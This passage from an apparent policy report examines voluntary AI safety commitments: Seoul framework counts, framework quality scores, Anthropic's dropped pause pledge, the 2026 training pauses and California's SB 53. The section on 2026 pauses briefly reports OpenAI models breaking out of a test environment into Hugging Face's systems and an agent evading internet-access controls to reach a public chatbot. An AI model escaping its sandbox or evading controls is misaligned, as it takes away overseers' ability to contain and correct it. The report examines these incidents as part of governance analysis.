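The *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (April 2025), from Business at OECD, the group that represents business at the organization, described the system as "aimed specifically at organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". A year later the emphasis had changed, and the OECD wanted to reach "beyond large model developers". The first round had already been broad. It included a preparatory school in South Korea and TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not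 applicable because it did not deploy advanced AI.

The new participants are mostly users of AI or small specialist firms. Ten of the 19 organizations that reported for the first time in 2026 are French, including RATP, which operates the Paris metro. No French organization had reported in the first round, so France's G7 presidency probably helped with recruitment. The total number of reports rose from 25 in the first round to 35 in 2026, but the number from major model developers stayed at five, counting Amazon in the first round and Cohere in its place in 2026.

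The questions for those five have become more demanding, which is the best argument against the charge of dilution. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes a question on how a company decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable", with a note citing the Seoul commitments' approach to thresholds. Another question covers who has the authority to release a model and what evidence they need. There are also new questions about AI agents, which act with some independence, and about the risks when several agents interact. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft says it contributed to the informal task force that wrote version 2.0.

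Tick-boxes should make it easier to compare companies, as Bogen and colleagues had wanted. They also make it easy to claim a practice without describing it, and the change of format makes it harder to compare a company's 2026 report with its 2025 report.

Wider participation could also help by giving companies a commercial reason to answer well. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers consider the reports when they choose suppliers, and a hospital or bank that buys an AI system has more power over the seller than a reader of the OECD's website does. Buyers would still need some way to tell a true answer from a false one.

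The greater risk of dilution is in the OECD's summaries. If most organizations in the next analysis use AI rather than build it, a finding about what "most organizations" do will contain little information about frontier models, the reason the G7 leaders began the process in 2023. The OECD can avoid this by reporting results separately for each role, since the new form already records each organization's role.

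## How many Seoul signatories published a safety framework

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This is the easiest promise to check in any of the four texts. Nine of the original 16 signatories kept it, and a tenth, xAI, finished its framework six months late. Two of the four companies that joined later also published one. The other eight companies published something narrower or nothing.

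METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists published safety frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which had the entries below in December 2025. The names of the original 16 signatories come from the text of the commitments in AGORA.

| What the company had published | Original 16 signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework on severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
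| A narrower document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

Safety frameworks were published by 10 of the 16 original signatories (62.5%) and 12 of all 20 signatories (60%). People sometimes give the figure as "12 of 16", but the 12 include Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16.

By coincidence, 12 of 16 would be correct if IBM and Samsung were counted. METR once described their papers as "similar documents" published in response to Seoul, but its later list is stricter. IBM's paper summarized the company's existing governance practices and had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

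### From the Paris deadline to 2026

When the Paris summit closed on 11 February 2025, nine of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, several very close to the deadline. Cohere (2025) announced its framework on the last day of the summit. xAI produced only a draft that month. In March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 frameworks among all the signatories, including xAI's draft.

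The total has not changed since. xAI released a final version in August 2025, but no company moved from the bottom row of the table to the top. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), revised in March 2026, has the last firm count and lists the same six companies as still having no framework. METR's comparison still gave 12 in November 2026, but its text dated from December 2025.

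Companies that already had a framework kept rewriting it. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its framework in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by November, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds.

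Missing the deadline had no official consequence. The French hosts left follow-up on the promised frameworks out of the summit programme, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Participants instead hastily arranged their own presentations in hotels around Paris, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories in its "Seoul Commitment Tracker". In its press release of 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten had not fully met the commitment and that six had earned an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, breaks down the tracker's result as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and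 six that fell short.

These figures are consistent with METR's, though they look worse. Six of the original signatories had no full framework on METR's list, and the Midas Project gave six Fs. If those are the same six companies, ten published a framework and four of the ten left out something they had promised. The Midas Project names Meta and xAI among the companies that failed on some component. Its grades are one group's opinion of quality, so they are less reliable than a count of documents.

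### The signatories without a framework

The best defence for some of these companies is that they do not build frontier models. A note to the Seoul text limits all the commitments to such models, which it defines as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company without such a model has no frontier risks to manage and arguably has nothing to put in a framework. This defence could apply to IBM or to Samsung, whose document is about AI on its devices.

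The defence has weaknesses. All 16 companies chose to sign a pledge about frontier models, and the two governments announced that they would publish frameworks. A strict reading of the definition would also excuse any company a few months behind the leaders, yet Naver and Cohere published frameworks without having the most advanced models. A company below the frontier could also explain in a page or two which model abilities would make it start testing for severe risks. METR has written a template for this, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*.

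Mistral, the French developer, argues instead that because anyone can download its model weights, customers decide how to adapt and use the models and can add the controls they need. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that open models that outsiders can examine are also a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral was responding to a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and did not offer these arguments as a reason for missing the Seoul deadline.

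Mistral is right that open models need different controls. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous request or close an account, but it can't do either once the model is on someone else's computer. The decision to release therefore matters more, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and to set limits beyond which they would not deploy, and both promises make sense for open models. Meta, which had also released open models, published a framework.

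Three of the six companies without a framework are Chinese: Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax. At least Zhipu and 01.AI also signed a domestic pledge. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists its first signatories. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between this pledge and the Seoul one, including promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what models can and can't do. These companies may therefore have adopted some of the same practices, but doing so does not fulfil their Seoul promise to publish a framework.

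### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the 12 frameworks in March 2025 and again that December, checking each for nine elements. It took those elements from the first three frameworks, published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the comparison partly measures how closely later companies followed those three.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Missing in December |
|---|---|---|---|
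| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
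| When or how often to test | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | 12 | None |

Six companies had all nine elements in December: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon lacked only the conditions for halting development.

The small rise during 2025 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. METR records updates to only four frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some of the new entries belong to Cohere and Nvidia, which have no recorded updates, so METR probably reread their unchanged documents and judged them more generously.

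The frameworks mostly deal with the same dangers. According to METR, the most common are help with making biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Some also cover large-scale persuasion, models that copy themselves across servers, or models that deceive their developers.

A safety framework without a capability threshold can still meet the Seoul commitments, because signatories may also define thresholds by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use a model.

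### How much the companies commit to

METR recorded whether an element was present, while Stelling and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI assessed how much each framework commits its company to do. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

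Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's third place.

| Area | Median | Best available |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
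| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The last column is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion, and it is almost triple the median. The gap is widest in governance, where good examples exist but few companies follow them. Scores for risk analysis are low in both columns, which suggests that nobody in the industry does it well yet.

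The frameworks were relatively strong on how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model, with nine of the 12 scoring at least 50%. Even weak frameworks scored well on some criteria. Naver, for example, promised to test its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, which earned 90% for that criterion.

The weakest areas are closer to the purpose of the Seoul text:

- **Unknown dangers.** No company scored above 10% for having a way to discover kinds of risk that it was not already looking for.
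- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. None combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability that would be too high.
- **Loss of control.** The median was 6% for measures against models that might act against their developers' wishes. Most companies described research they hoped to do.
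- **Independent checks.** Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and all 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

Much of the frameworks' wording lets the company decide how far to go. Meta, for example, promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as is "commercially practicable". Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

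The two studies can reach very different results for the same passage. On security, xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR credits this as security for model weights, while Stelling and colleagues give xAI zero for describing its security measures, because nobody could use that sentence to check what xAI does.

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious and goes well beyond what anyone agreed to in Seoul, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. The researchers also read only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. A company's practices can also be worse than its framework suggests. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which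 Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version a month after the release.

The ratings also apply to documents that several companies have since replaced. Anthropic's score, for instance, is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025.

### A framework without a measurable threshold

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, published its framework on time but set no limit on severe risk. In its announcement, Cohere linked the framework to the Seoul summit. The 19-page document covers data security, bias, outside testing for security flaws and launch approval, which the chief executive delegates to the chief scientist.

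The closest thing to a threshold is Cohere's "bright line" for deciding that a model is acceptable (Cohere, 2025). A new model can go on sale if tests show "no significant regressions" from models Cohere has already launched.

This test is relative, so a new model could give harmful answers to 20 of every 100 test questions and still pass if the existing model did the same. Cohere also does not define how large a "significant" regression is. If none of the tests covers a dangerous skill, such as helping to design a biological weapon, a model could acquire that skill and still pass.

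Cohere left out such dangers on purpose, arguing that research on catastrophic risks is immature and often lacks a clear account of how the harm would happen. Studies of biological risk, for example, tend to look only at access to information, which is one step towards a weapon, and don't systematically compare AI models with an ordinary internet search. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks it can measure today, and rates examples such as discriminatory hiring summaries and insecure code by likelihood and severity. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere their highest score for ranking risks this way, though its overall score was the lowest of the 12.

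Cohere's approach is a reasonable way to decide what to test first in business software, but the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. Cohere met the commitment to publish a framework but not the commitment on thresholds.

### What the pledge caused

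The Seoul commitments did not prompt every framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its first in May 2024, the month of the summit. The other seven original signatories with frameworks are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only the three early ones, but by March 2025 its comparison covered 12.

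The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, since so many companies would probably not have finished in the same few days otherwise. The file name of Amazon's framework contains what look like the dates 7 and 9 February, Meta published its framework shortly before the summit, and Cohere published on the summit's final day.

Companies also faced other pressure to publish frameworks, including the British government's earlier request for safety policies and the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which deals with similar documents. Some of the seven might therefore have published one in 2025 anyway. There are few similar companies that did not sign to compare them with. Stelling and colleagues mention two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and neither has a framework. The three Chinese companies that signed have none either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese companies.

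Even so, seven companies produced a document they had not had before, most of them close to a date they had agreed to. That is better evidence that signing had an effect than anything in the record of the White House commitments, where companies got credit for work they had started before signing. It is only weak evidence against the view that quick pledges are empty, because a company gives up far less by writing a framework than by delaying a product launch.

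The result gives more support to the view that design matters most. Nine of the original 16 companies kept the exact promise, to publish by a set date. The looser promise, to set thresholds of their own choosing, produced weaker results. Eight had capability thresholds by December 2025, and most of those were too vague for an outsider to test. The same companies made both promises on the same day, so differences in signatories or timing don't affect this comparison, as they could when comparing separate agreements. But deciding how much risk is too much is harder than publishing a document, which could explain part of the gap.

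## Whether companies kept the promise to stop

Publishing a framework takes some staff time, but another promise in the Seoul text could require a company to give up a product. In the version that AGORA reproduces, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case where "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Mitigations are safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or protection against theft.

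The promise to stop is the most expensive one to keep in the four texts. The White House signatories agreed to test models before release, but not to hold back a model that did badly. The Seoul clause makes no exception for what rivals do, so a company could have to shelve a model it had spent years preparing while its rivals kept selling theirs.

It is also hard to tell whether a company is keeping this promise, because a company that never builds a model too dangerous to release keeps it without giving anything up. The best evidence is therefore whether and how companies changed the promise's wording as their models became more capable, and how they responded when something went wrong.

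### Anthropic's promise and its exception

Anthropic has the fullest record, because it publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a date. The first version, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter levels for more capable models. The levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its development moved faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to the policy sentence quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

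The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, five months after signing the Seoul text, Anthropic issued version 2.0, which made the exception much wider. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers still took the promise to be firm.

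Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and separately lists stricter "industry-wide recommendations", such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

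The company did not lower its existing safeguards. Since May 2025 it had applied its third safety level to some models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it promised to keep protections at least that strong. What it gave up was a promise about future, more dangerous models. Several new measures took that promise's place:

| New measure | What Anthropic undertakes | Main limit |
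|---|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | To publish safety goals and grade its own progress | The goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Risk Reports | To explain every three to six months how risky its models are and why it is going ahead | Anthropic writes the reports and decides what to remove from the public version |
| External review | To let outside experts read a nearly complete report and publish their comments | Compulsory only if the report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out a lot |
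| Conditions tied to competitors | To delay if it has a clear lead, or if every close rival has strong safeguards that it has not matched | Anthropic judges whether the conditions apply |

Version 3.0 sets a high threshold for "highly capable" models. They must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Anthropic has met some of the roadmap's goals. One was to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system that did this by 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but a dated goal with a defined test is easier to check than most of what companies promised the White House.

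Later revisions did not bring the pause back. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). This added no duty, since any company is free to stop its own work. Version 3.2 gave more power over external review to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. In version 3.4, dated 8 July, Anthropic kept the sentence about not committing unilaterally.

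### The company's reasons and the reaction

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons:

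- **Tests gave unclear answers.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
- **Governments had not acted.** The company had hoped that dangerous capabilities would persuade them to require safeguards across the industry, but federal politics moved towards competition and growth.
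- **Some safeguards may be impossible alone.** It cites a finding by the research organization RAND that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The first of these explains less than it seems to. When Anthropic was unsure about biological risk in 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and it reports that their cost was reasonable. The safeguards for later levels might cost more than was reasonable, and Anthropic writes that it chose to restructure the policy before it reached those levels. This is close to what critics of voluntary pledges had predicted, that a company would change its promise before keeping it became expensive.

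Williams and Freund mention a better argument for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Any promise to stop at a threshold has the same flaw if the company that made it also decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, expected some people to be upset. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

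The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also reports a worry that other companies could follow Anthropic's example and ask why they should make a promise that it could not.

Williams and Freund, giving their own views in a post on the GovAI website, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown the world that the danger was serious, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number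 of staff for the roadmap's goals. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that only rules that apply to everyone will solve the problem.

They defend the company by comparing its options. It could have kept the promise by pausing, and fallen behind its rivals, or by using the exception, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little to the existing danger. They think it did better to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They also admit to being less worried than others, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. That makes the loss of the promise less regrettable, but it also suggests that the promise was never worth much.

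Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let someone else, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, decide when the exception applied.

### Whether the new policy fits the Seoul clause

The Seoul clause is hard to reconcile with version 3.0. The clause forbids going ahead when safeguards can't keep a model's risks below the threshold, but in version 3.0 Anthropic sets out how it could proceed in almost exactly that case. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk and still wants to proceed, it may rely partly on a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models. Its board and the Trust must then approve the report.

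Suppose Anthropic's model gives a terrorist group a 3% chance of making a biological weapon, and the company had set its limit at 1%. Under the Seoul clause, the company must bring the figure down or stop. Suppose also that a rival's model already gives the same group a 2.9% chance. On a marginal analysis, Anthropic's model adds only 0.1 percentage points, so releasing it looks acceptable.

Anthropic has two possible defences, both based on the wording of the Seoul text. One is that companies may define thresholds in several ways, including by "other relevant risk factors", so perhaps a company could define its threshold by the danger it adds. But the text is about severe risks "posed by a model or system", which most naturally means the model's own risk, and Anthropic has not published a threshold based on added danger.

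The other defence is stronger, because the permission to change approaches covers all eight paragraphs of the Seoul text, including the one with the stopping clause. Anthropic also published its changes and reasons in detail, as the text requires. It can therefore claim to have followed the procedure while giving up the text's most important promise. The permission may not allow a company to abandon the purpose of its approach, but the text names nobody who could decide that.

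This report classifies Anthropic's promise to stop as weakened. The weakening began in October 2024 with a wider exception in a footnote, so the 2026 version mainly brought the main text into line with that footnote.

Amodei has since offered a looser version of the old promise. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise doesn't depend on what competitors do, but it has no threshold, so nobody outside the company could tell when it applied.

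### Changes at other companies

In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception, OpenAI added a similar one to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any adjustment. Both exceptions tie a company's safeguards to the conduct of the least careful frontier developer.

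The broadest comparison is the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety index, published in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own as they approached their limits, and that some cited conditions tied to competitors. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". The institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding". It also complained that nobody outside Google DeepMind's executive leadership clearly has the power to halt a release, and that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own safety advisory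 group.

The institute campaigns for stricter rules and organized an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the index's indicators is whether companies endorsed that statement. Seven reviewers gave the grades, but the institute chose what to measure. Still, its findings about Anthropic and about OpenAI's exception match the companies' own documents.

The finding also groups very different changes under "weakened or voided". In its December 2025 comparison, METR still credited all four companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment, even though OpenAI had made its condition easier to avoid by adding its exception eight months earlier. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing its promise, but the reviewers still gave its safety framework a B-, the highest grade in that category.

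These changes count against the view that exact promises last longer. The promise to stop at a published threshold is one of the clearest in any of the frameworks, and four leading developers loosened it within about two years of the Seoul summit. They kept vaguer and less demanding promises, such as doing safety research. Supporters of careful design can reply that the promise was exact but didn't meet their other requirement, that an outsider decide when a company has reached its threshold.

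### The stops of 2026

From August 2026, however, companies began to stop. None of these stops was permanent.

| When | Company | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | A hacking incident, and signs that a model might have reached a critical threshold |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An AI agent got around internet restrictions |
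| November 2026 to January 2027, at least | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse not yet good enough |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.)

OpenAI's August slowdown is the best candidate for a promise that worked. On 7 August, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its coming Astra model and was slowing work on it, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the "critical" threshold in its own framework, which is more cautious than a narrow reading of the Seoul clause would require.

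But a few weeks earlier, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cites both this incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. It is impossible to tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough, but the framework at least gave staff a defined level to compare the model with and a public reason to slow down.

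The September stop followed directly from an incident on the 20th, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the controls on internet access and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in 北京商报, a Beijing business newspaper, monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI described the incident as less severe than the earlier one and decided not to restart that training run. ChatGPT and its other public products stayed online, so the stop probably delayed its research more than it reduced its immediate sales.

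Relying on incidents to make companies stop is less safe than relying on promises, because a company then acts only after something has gone wrong. The Seoul clause was meant to make companies act before that. A pledge can still help after an incident by making it seem normal to stop, but the reason OpenAI gave in September was that its controls had failed.

Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, meaning behaviour in line with human intentions and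 values. He presents the delay as the company's own decision rather than something its policy required.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had met a threshold in that policy. Its 10 November filing, quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, concerned the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based the finding on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had reached that point. The old policy would have called for stronger safeguards or a pause after a similar finding, while the new one mainly leads to security projects, closer internal monitoring and outside review. Anthropic delayed training after it had dropped its promise to do so, which suggests that something other than a written promise can make a company wait.

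Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei describing two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. The pause is the best evidence against critics who say companies won't make sacrifices such as holding back a model that is ready to sell, although this evidence comes from Anthropic's own account and the release may come soon.

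Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading can't show what a longer pause would cost. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have been due to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't settle that from an essay. But Nolan also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which makes it less likely that the pause was just an ordinary gap in the schedule.

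### Why it is hard to stop alone

An example shows why companies that want to be careful may still not pause. Two companies each decide whether to pause or continue. The table shows how many points one company gains, counting both its profits and its interest in avoiding a disaster. The numbers are invented, and the other company's table would be the same.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
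| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company continues | 3 | 2 |

If the rival pauses, the company does better by pausing too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), because both become safer and neither falls behind. If the rival continues, the company does worse by pausing (0 rather than 2), because it loses customers and the danger remains. Both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but they can still end up racing if they don't trust each other.

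Pausing is the better choice for the company if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. At 90%, pausing is worth 3.6 points on average and continuing is worth 2.9. At 50%, pausing is worth 2 and continuing is worth 2.5.

More competitors make this harder. Suppose a pause pays off only if every rival joins, and each is independently 90% likely to join. With three rivals, the chance that all of them pause is 73%, and pausing is still the better choice. With four, the chance falls to 66%, and continuing becomes better. Each company at Seoul had 15 fellow signatories, and with 15 rivals the chance is 21%. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because most of those 15 were not close rivals and real companies watch one another. But one company's refusal can still be enough to change what all the others do.

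Anthropic's conditions on competitors follow this logic. It promises to delay if it has "strong evidence" that all its close rivals have strong safeguards, so the promise no longer applies if even one of them is careless or secretive. It also promises to delay while it has a clear lead, when waiting would hurt its position least. That second promise weakens as rivals catch up. Amodei says the gap between leading American companies is rarely more than a few months. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead.

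### What a joint promise would change

In the example, pausing would be the sensible choice for both companies, selfish as they are, if each could be nearly certain that the other had really stopped. An inspector at each company could provide that assurance by confirming that training had halted. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what Johnson calls "employee-like access". Evaluators with similar access at every leading company could do this job if they were allowed to report what they saw.

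Verification would not be enough if a company gained more by continuing while its rival paused. Suppose that doing so were worth 5 points instead of 3. Each company would then do better by continuing whatever the other did, even if an inspector could confirm that the other had paused. A joint promise would also need a penalty. If a company lost 2 points for breaking the agreement, continuing while its rival paused would again be worth 3 points, less than the 4 for keeping the promise. A contract or a law could impose such a penalty, but none of the voluntary texts does.

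Companies have started to ask for such arrangements. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI companies may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading companies to act jointly and for governments to change the companies' incentives and help with monitoring. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference gives some idea of how much longer a company may be willing to wait if its rivals have to wait too.

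These calls came with heavy conditions, at least in the first half of 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all supported the option of a pause, but none offered to stop first. Their support depended on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on the same verifiable terms.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Dario Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction but too small. He argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible to show China that the concern is serious, and to resume slowly only if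 negotiations fail. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

A joint promise to pause would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Seoul signatories left each company to settle these terms for itself.

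## Which voluntary practices became law

Legislators have turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties. Laws in California and the European Union now require large AI developers to write a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither state's law includes the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be reduced enough, and only the European rules give that promise legal backing.

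The promises came before the laws, as supporters of quickly written agreements had predicted. But that order alone doesn't show that the promises caused the laws, since some legislators began drafting bills before companies made the promises those laws most resemble.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

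The central duty closely matches the Seoul promise. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. A developer counts as large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

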